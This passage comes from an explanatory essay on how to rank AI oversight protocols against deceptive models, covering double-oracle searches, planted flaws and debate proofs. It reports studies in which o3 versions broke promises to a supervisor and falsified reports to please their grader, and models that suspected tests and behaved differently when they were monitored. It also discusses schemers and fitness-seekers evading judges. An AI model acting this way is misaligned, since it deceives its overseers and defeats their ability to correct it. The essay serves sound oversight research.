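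The evidence is better on whether training makes models take their grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker is hard to recognise because it acts like a model with good intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

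To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on about 9,000 invented documents each, such as news articles and internal memos. In one experiment, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The second copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

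Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| Promises broken | Model believes the grader rewards finishing | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or the law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

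These versions had no safety training, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a released model would do. The change during training is more informative because it suggests that selection by a grader can produce an AI that chooses its behaviour according to the grader. If so, an average over fixed deceivers would be the wrong score even for a developer who had not trained any model to deceive. The late version is also easier to deter. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the early version. Its behaviour depended on what it believed about the grader, so an overseer's commitment is useful only if the AI knows about it.

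More varied training may strengthen the tendency. The post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which an AI can either learn separate skills for each task or reason about what earns reward. Progress at reasoning about reward on one task carries over to others, so with enough different tasks this habit can become dominant even if it was rare at first. The result requires that the habit improves scores on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at the tasks themselves doesn't help an AI that reasons about reward. The model is a reason to run experiments, but it is weak evidence about any particular system.

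### Models that suspect a test

Højmark and colleagues conveyed the grader's preference through documents rather than in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a prompt like that as a test. Some models did, including GPT-5.5, which in one example treated a conflict between the grader and the users as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their developers release them, has found the same suspicion in newer systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The report adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on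 whether anyone is monitoring them.

A model that considers whether it is in a test may conclude that it isn't, or behave the same either way, so 96% is not the share of runs in which the result was misleading. Still, a modest change in behaviour could lead an evaluator to choose the wrong protocol. If a model argued for a false answer on 5% of questions in tests and 25% in use, then with the invented figures for consultancy and debate, consultancy would win the test by 77% to 73.5%, but debate would do better in use by 67.5% to 65%. Using agent score difference would avoid this error, but not the error caused by a model that lied less skilfully in tests.

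### The case for expecting ordinary models

Today's models rarely choose to lie in oversight experiments. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side, it usually picked the correct one, and it always did once they told it the correct answer, so its false answers were apparently mistakes. For a developer with a model like this, a protocol that corrects honest errors may be more useful than one that withstands a skilled liar.

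*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) also gives a general reason not to assume that training will produce the worst possible deceiver. It argues that a misaligned AI would search for whatever its overseers had missed, but the training algorithm isn't searching for misaligned AIs. If a few harmful models could survive training, the developer therefore needs to know how common they are, not just that they exist. For example, if half the models that training might produce were safe, the developer would have an even chance of getting a safe one.

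This is a good reason to use probabilities when predicting what kind of AI will emerge from training, even for someone who assumes the worst about what a deceptive AI would do next. But the reason is weaker when the judge's verdicts are the reward, because training then does search for answers that the judge accepts, whether or not they are true. This happened to the baseline that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained without a critic.

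Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two kinds of misaligned AI. Fitness-seekers want whatever causes training to favour them, such as a high reward for their current actions. Schemers pursue long-term goals and behave well only when it serves those goals. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that schemers need extra reasoning to stop seeking fitness when something else would serve their goals better. An AI never uses that reasoning in training, so the reasoning might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

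In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers more likely than classic schemers and easier to defend against. Separate copies generally don't share a goal, and many would settle for something the developer could easily provide. Preparing for them may therefore be a better use of effort than preparing for a schemer that wants control of the world's resources. But Redwood Research expects vastly superhuman fitness-seekers to pose an enormous risk.

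However, a protocol's average performance may not show how well it would do against the more likely kind of AI. A fitness-seeker that wants the judge's approval has a strong incentive to find the lie that the judge accepts most often. Protocols may therefore need to be ranked by their worst case, even if a fitness-seeker is less dangerous than a schemer.

### The case for planning for the worst

Shlegeris thinks worst-case assumptions are right when an AI is optimising against its overseers. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a danger they miss. Blocking some of its strategies achieves little while others remain. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, the risk remains because the AI is looking for those actions.

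Other reasons to assume the worst case don't depend on a hostile AI. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is rarely true, but they assume it because a method that works under that assumption also works when fewer people are listening. A commenter on the post adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one. Shlegeris also considers failures that are individually unlikely, such as a terrorist joining the people who label training data and corrupting it. There may be a hundred equally plausible scenarios, so it makes sense for somebody to work on preventing them.

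The cryptographers' argument supports a guarantee better than it supports a ranking. Protocol B catches at least 45% against each of the three deceivers in the invented table. But against the crude liar B catches 60% and A catches 95%, so a developer who chose B for its floor would do worse than with A if every deceiver turned out to be crude. In cryptography, the drawbacks of the extra security may be small enough that nobody minds.

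Shlegeris's argument about where to direct effort has a different limit, which is that it doesn't establish which deceivers a protocol will meet. The argument is that extra work matters most when success and failure are about equally likely. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore concentrate on situations that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks disaster likely should concentrate on situations that are better. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, distinguishes believing that things will go badly from choosing to work on the cases where they do. A researcher deciding which protocols to develop can reasonably choose cases this way, but a developer choosing a protocol to use next month needs a belief about which deceivers it will face.

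That belief doesn't have to be certain. Let *h* be the chance that the AI knows the protocol and picks the best deceiver against it, and suppose that otherwise each of the three original deceivers is equally likely. A protocol's expected catch rate is then

(1 − *h*) × average + *h* × floor.

Protocol A has a lower average and a lower floor than C, so the choice is between B and C. B is better when *h* is above 31%. If a successful deception by an AI that chooses its strategy does ten times as much harm as any other, B is better when *h* is above about 4%. Tests on models that were following instructions to lie, or that suspected they were being tested, can hardly show that *h* is lower than that.

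## How to test protocols against deceivers that adapt

An evaluator who can't rule out that an AI will adapt to the oversight protocol has to test with deceivers that adapt too. In the simplest design, the evaluator alternates between finding the best deceiver against the current protocols and finding the best protocol against the current deceivers, stopping when neither search produces anything new.

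### The double-oracle method

This procedure comes from McMahan, Gordon and Blum's *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). They wanted to plan a robot's route past sensors that an opponent had hidden in a building. There were too many routes to list, but a fast algorithm could find the best route against any mixture of sensor positions. They called such an algorithm an oracle, and a double oracle uses one for each side. For oversight, each round has three steps.

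1. Find the equilibrium of the game that contains only the protocols and deceivers found so far.
2. Find the deceiver that does best against the overseer's equilibrium mixture, and the protocol that does best against the AI's.
3. Add whichever of these are new. If neither is new, stop.

Starting from protocol A and the crude liar, the method takes five rounds on the invented table.

| Round | Protocols | Deceivers | Equilibrium | Added | Limits on *v*\* |
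|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Crude | A against crude | Patient liar | 20 to 95 |
| 2 | A | Crude, patient | A against patient | B | 20 to 55 |
| 3 | A, B | Crude, patient | B against patient | Persuader | 45 to 55 |
| 4 | A, B | All three | ¼ A, ¾ B against ⅛ patient, ⅞ persuader | C | 46.3 to 73.8 |
| 5 | A, B, C | All three | ⅚ B, ⅙ C against 7/12 patient, 5/12 persuader | Nothing | 50.8 |

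The last column gives limits on *v*\*, the highest catch rate the overseer can guarantee. The lower limit is the catch rate of the overseer's current mixture against the deceiver that best evades it. The upper limit is the highest catch rate any protocol achieves against the AI's current mixture. McMahan and colleagues track both limits, so they can stop in any round and know how far the current solution could be from *v*\*.

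When the limits meet, the evaluator has solved the whole game, even if some strategies never entered the table. This can save a lot of work. In one of McMahan and colleagues' problems, the opponent had 328 possible sensor positions, and the method finished in 47 rounds.

The double oracle algorithm can also be extremely slow, as Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. In one of their games, two players each choose a number. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The best reply to 5 is 6, the best reply to 6 is 7, and so the algorithm moves up one number at a time. If the numbers have 20 binary digits, there are about a million of them. A search for deceivers would be slow in the same way if each new deceiver only slightly outdid the last, so small improvements don't show that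 the search is nearly finished.

Stopping early also risks ending on a round that is worse than the one before. In the invented run, the gap between the limits grows from 10 points in round three to 27.5 in round four, because the AI's new mixture relies on the persuader and the overseer has not yet found C. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-strategy game in which one more round raises the players' total exploitability from 2 to 4. The paper's alternative method chooses each side's mixture against every possible opponent, not only those already in the table. In the same game it reduces the total to 4/3, and it never increases the total from one round to the next. An evaluator who can't use this method should at least keep the mixture with the best guarantee from any round.

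### When the responses are learned

No algorithm can calculate the best deceiver against a human judge or a large language model, so an evaluator has to train one and hope it comes close. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot et al., 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles, which extend the double oracle to this situation. According to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang et al., 2024), they differ from the double oracle by allowing approximate responses, estimating scores from simulated play, and allowing new strategies to train against a mixture other than the equilibrium.

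That last change helps against overfitting, because a deceiver trained only against the equilibrium mixture may do badly against everything else. One remedy in the survey gives every strategy found so far at least a small chance of appearing as a training opponent.

Stopping proves much less when the responses are approximate. Suppose the search in round three of the invented run had missed the persuader. The process would have stopped with B against the patient liar and an apparent guarantee of 55%, although B's floor is 45% and no mixture can guarantee more than 50.8%. Bighashdel and colleagues call such a result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that the evaluator failed to rule it out as an equilibrium with the resources available.

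Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Code-Space Response Oracles* how much the quality of the search matters. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each new response as a program. The model either wrote the program in one attempt, revised it up to ten times if it was losing, or evolved many versions of it. They ran 20 rounds of each method in a repeated version of Leduc poker, then tested the final mixtures of programs against three opponents.

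| How the responses were found | Average winnings | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Revision | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Evolutionary search | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Neural network trained by trial and error | 13.3 | 58.4 |

All four rows come from the same overall procedure, so an evaluator who reports only the procedure omits the most important information. The worst opponent for the language model's programs was always a near-equilibrium player. The pool had only three opponents, so the true worst cases are probably worse than the ones measured.

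In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the evolutionary search again had a smaller worst loss than one attempt (25.2 versus 66.7, both noisy figures), but it won far less on average (50.5 points versus 130.2). Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium, so later programs gain nothing by learning to exploit them. Programs also have the practical advantage over neural networks that people can read them, so an evaluator could see how a new deceiver works and whether it is a near copy of an old one.

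### A separate search for each protocol

Double oracle finds the best mixture of protocols, but it may not find each protocol's floor. In the invented run, nobody searched for deceivers against C alone. C's floor of 30 comes from the patient liar, which was added to the table as the response to A. Suppose another deceiver gets every false answer past C, while B catches 62% of them. The final mixture uses C for a sixth of questions, so it catches 51.7% of this deceiver's false answers, slightly more than its guarantee of 50.8%. Double oracle would correctly leave this deceiver out, because it doesn't lower the mixture's guarantee. But C's floor would be zero, and C could drop from second place to last in a ranking by worst case.

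To rank protocols by floor, an evaluator therefore has to search for deceivers against each protocol separately, then test every deceiver found against all the protocols. The searches need equal effort, or a new protocol that one team attacked for a week will look better than an old one that many teams have attacked for years. Equal effort is hard to define because a debate takes more computation per question than a consultancy, so one search may use several times as much computation as another with the same number of attempts. The evaluator has to choose a unit of effort, such as judge verdicts, computing time or hours of human work, and give every search the same starting material.

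Even when protocols are tested with equal effort, their ranking can depend on how much effort that is. The next table uses the forger, the deceiver from the section on exploitability that B catches only 10% of the time, on the assumption that finding the forger takes a long search.

| Lowest catch rate found (invented figures) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol B | 60 | 45 | 10 |
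| Protocol C | 70 | 30 | 30 |

C leads after 100 attempts, B after 1,000 and C again after 10,000. Readers can't see these changes from a single column, so evaluators should publish a curve of score against search effort. Developers can then compare the curve with the effort they expect from the AI. If they plan to train the AI on a million of the judge's verdicts, the score after 10,000 attempts is a poor guide to how well the protocol will work.

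Every figure in the table is still only an upper limit on a protocol's floor, so no search, however long, can prove that one protocol has a higher floor than another. If a search finds no strategy that lowers a figure, that is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search would probably have found one if it did.

### Checking the search

An evaluator can estimate that probability by running the search on problems where the answer is already known. Timbers and colleagues did this with small card games. In Leduc poker, calculating an exact best response takes about 30 microseconds, while their learned version took 150 seconds. Leduc doesn't need the learned version, but comparing it with the exact response shows how much it misses. To test oversight the same way, an evaluator could use a fixed AI judge and a list of 10,000 prepared arguments, try all of them to find the exact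 floor, and then check how close the search comes with 500 attempts.

A small test may be too easy, so evaluators can also plant weaknesses in full-sized protocols. They might secretly instruct an AI judge to accept any answer that cites a certain made-up journal, then see whether a team that doesn't know about the instruction finds it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a protocol has a flaw of some kind, and the team finds 80% of planted flaws of that kind. If the team finds no unplanted flaw, the chance that one exists falls to 17%. If the team finds only 30% of planted flaws, the same result lowers the chance only to 41%.

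Estimating these figures takes more than a handful of trials. Finding eight of ten planted flaws is compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because they include only flaws that somebody thought of. A search that works well on consultancy may work badly on debate, so the evaluator should plant flaws in every protocol being compared.

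### The worst of many noisy scores

The lowest of many scores tends to underestimate how well a protocol does against its worst deceiver. Suppose a protocol has a 50% chance of catching each false answer, whichever deceiver gives it, and the evaluator tests each deceiver on a separate set of 100 false answers. Each score then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so some scores will fall below 50% by chance.

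| Number of deceivers tested | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lowest score (true rate 50%) | 50 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 37.5 |

A protocol tested against 100 deceivers would look 7 points worse than an identical one tested against five. The same effect would make a curve of score against search effort slope downwards even if the search had found nothing.

Choosing the worst deceiver on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes the selection bias, although the new score is still only an upper limit on the floor. Choosing the best of several protocols tends to make the winner's score too high, because the winner probably had some luck. The winner therefore needs to be scored on a further set of questions before anyone quotes its score. Noise tends to make a floor look too low and a weak search makes it look too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors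 to cancel.

### A standard test for image classifiers

Research on image classifiers is a useful precedent for equal effort. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers proposed many defences and usually tested each with attacks of their own choosing. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand. An image counts as safe only if all four fail. They ran it on more than fifty published models, and all but one were less accurate under attack than their developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

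RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and others started the same year, ranks classifiers by their AutoAttack scores under a common limit on how much the pixels may change. But a standard set of attacks can miss an unusual defence's weakness. Also in 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each one, even though the defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks. RobustBench therefore also lists the lower score when someone finds a stronger attack, and flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. AutoAttack now serves as a minimum test that a defence has to pass before its score deserves attention.

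A standard panel of deceivers could do the same job for oversight, as long as nobody treated a good score as a guaranteed minimum. It would be harder to build because nobody can list all the arguments a deceiver might use, whereas a limit on pixel changes defines exactly what a classifier's attacker may do. That attacker can also calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's verdict, but a deceiver can't do the same calculation for a human judge.

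### Choosing a varied pool by tournament

The members of such a panel should differ in ways that matter for the ranking. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to choose varied opponents. Its algorithm takes two sides of a game, such as a cat and a mouse, and improves them in turn. In each generation it produces up to a thousand strategies for one side and keeps 50 as opponents for the other.

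Their best method plays each new strategy against the previous 50 opponents and ranks those opponents from easiest to hardest for that strategy. It then groups strategies with similar rankings and keeps the strongest from each group. For oversight, this would mean ranking the protocols by how hard they are for each deceiver to beat, then grouping deceivers with similar rankings. Clones would fall into the same group, while a deceiver whose ranking reversed the usual order would get its own group.

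Anne and colleagues compared the tournament method with choosing opponents at random and with choosing them for how different their play looked. They gave every method 1.5 million evaluations, repeated each run 20 times, and tested the results against one combined pool from all the methods. In the cat-and-mouse game, they scored each set of cats by how well its best cat for the job did against the mouse that set found hardest. The tournament method scored 0.81, random choice 0.48 and choice by appearance 0.47, where anything above 0.5 means a catch. Choosing opponents whose play looked different evidently did not ensure that they posed different problems.

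The invented protocols rank A, C, B against both the forger and the crude liar, so grouping by order would put the two together. The method would keep only the forger, which gets more past the protocols on average. Three protocols have only six possible orders, so the method could easily drop a useful deceiver. Grouping by the scores themselves would avoid this but would be more sensitive to noise.

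Anne and colleagues used six measures of success, and some were uninformative. In Pong, every method had a worst-case score of zero, so that measure couldn't distinguish between the methods, although the win rates could.

### What proofs can add

Searching for deceivers that beat a protocol can only lower the estimate of its worst-case performance. Raising the estimate requires a proof that no deceiver of a certain kind can succeed. Irving and colleagues gave the first such argument for debate in 2018. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game within 50 moves. There may be too many lines of play to check, but a judge who knows only the rules can let the debaters play the game and see who wins. If both play perfectly, the debater who is right will win.

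This lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that requires, and that the judge always reads the final position correctly.

Requiring the honest debater to have unlimited computation is unrealistic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2023) removes this requirement. It considers answers that follow from a long but feasible series of steps, some of which call for human judgment. One debater writes out the steps, the other points to one it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than the steps take, and wins even if the opponent can do exponentially more.

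This guarantee holds only if such a series of steps exists and the honest debater can produce it. The theorem does not cover an AI that recognises a right answer but cannot derive it in checkable steps. When people judge the same point differently, the debaters argue about how likely each judgment is. The guarantee then also requires that small changes in those probabilities not change the final answer much.

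A dishonest debater can still exploit arguments that are too complicated to check. It might offer a hundred supporting claims, one of them false, without either debater knowing which. An opponent who has to point to the false claim would lose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw, because it can express doubt about the whole argument by lowering every probability a little.

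An honest prover can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly. A chain of a hundred independent steps that must all hold isn't stable, because even at 99% confidence in each step, the chance that all of them hold is 37%. So the guarantee may not cover some true answers, and the judge still has to be right about the simplest claims.

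These theorems cover deceivers that nobody has thought of, which no pool can do, but the evaluator has to check whether their assumptions hold. If a judge is right about 95% of single steps, a deceiver will steer the debate towards the other 5%, so the judge's accuracy does not make the debate 95% reliable. The evaluator still has to run a worst-case search, but can run it on the judge's short decisions, which are much easier to test than whole debates. The evaluator also has to test separately whether training brings the debaters close enough to equilibrium for the theorem to apply.

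### Between average and worst case

An evaluator with some evidence about likely deceivers can give that evidence partial weight. In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a way to do this in poker, called the restricted Nash response. They assume that the opponent follows a known model with some probability and can otherwise play any strategy, and they compute an equilibrium of that game. The resulting strategy does best against the model among all strategies that guarantee at least a certain worst-case payoff.

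The model is the pool with two extra crude liars, and *h* is again the chance that the AI chooses its deceiver freely. The overseer can mix protocols, and the AI can't learn which one comes next.

| Best mixture (invented figures) | Average against the model | Floor | Best when *h* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 71 | 20 | Below 30% |
| ¼ A, ¾ B | 59.8 | 46.3 | 30% to 34.5% |
| ⅚ B, ⅙ C | 57.3 | 50.8 | Above 34.5% |

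The compromise in the middle row is best only over a narrow range of *h*, so in this example most of the benefit comes from knowing roughly how large *h* is. The compromise also beats using B alone, which has an average of 56 and a floor of 45.

Another approach, used by Guo (2026) in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, is to consider only strategies whose guaranteed result is within a chosen distance of the equilibrium strategy's. A player can then use any model of the opponent to choose among them, and even if the model is wrong, the expected result can't fall below the guaranteed minimum.

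Guo mainly studies a bias in such models. In poker, players who fold don't show their cards, so observers see a misleading sample of hands, and seeing more hands doesn't correct it. Developers have a similar problem because they mostly learn about the deceptions that their protocol caught. Suppose a developer uses protocol A and faces the three original deceivers equally often. A catches 95% of the crude liar's answers but only 20% of the patient liar's, so the crude liar makes up 58% of the known cases and the patient liar 12%. If the developer weights the pool by these shares, A averages 72 and C averages 68, so the protocol already in use looks better. With the true, equal weights, C leads by 60 to 55.

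Guo corrects the bias by sometimes playing a hand to the end to see the opponent's cards, using only strategies that respect the floor. In one simulated test with a million hands, this raised the gain that Guo could certify from 0.485 to 0.692. A developer could similarly send a random sample of accepted answers to a slower, more reliable check.

### What to report

Rice and colleagues' checklist for network defence covers how to set up a comparison. A ranking of oversight protocols also needs the following.

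1. The full score table, with every protocol against every deceiver, and how often each protocol rejects honest answers. Readers can then apply their own weights or calculate floors and equilibria themselves.
2. The pool. For each deceiver that came out of a search, readers need to know which protocol the search targeted. They also need to know which deceivers are near copies and which ones the evaluator left out.
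3. The search effort for each protocol, in the same units, with the curve of score against effort. Failed searches belong here too, along with how often the same search found planted weaknesses.
4. The uncertainty, including whether the worst scores come from fresh questions. Lanctot and colleagues measure the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs that they put in opposite orders. An evaluator could resample the questions many times and report how often each pair of protocols changes places.
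5. The reason for the weights. Equal weights need one as well, because clones can distort them. If the weights come from past incidents, the evaluator should add which protocol was in use when people discovered them.
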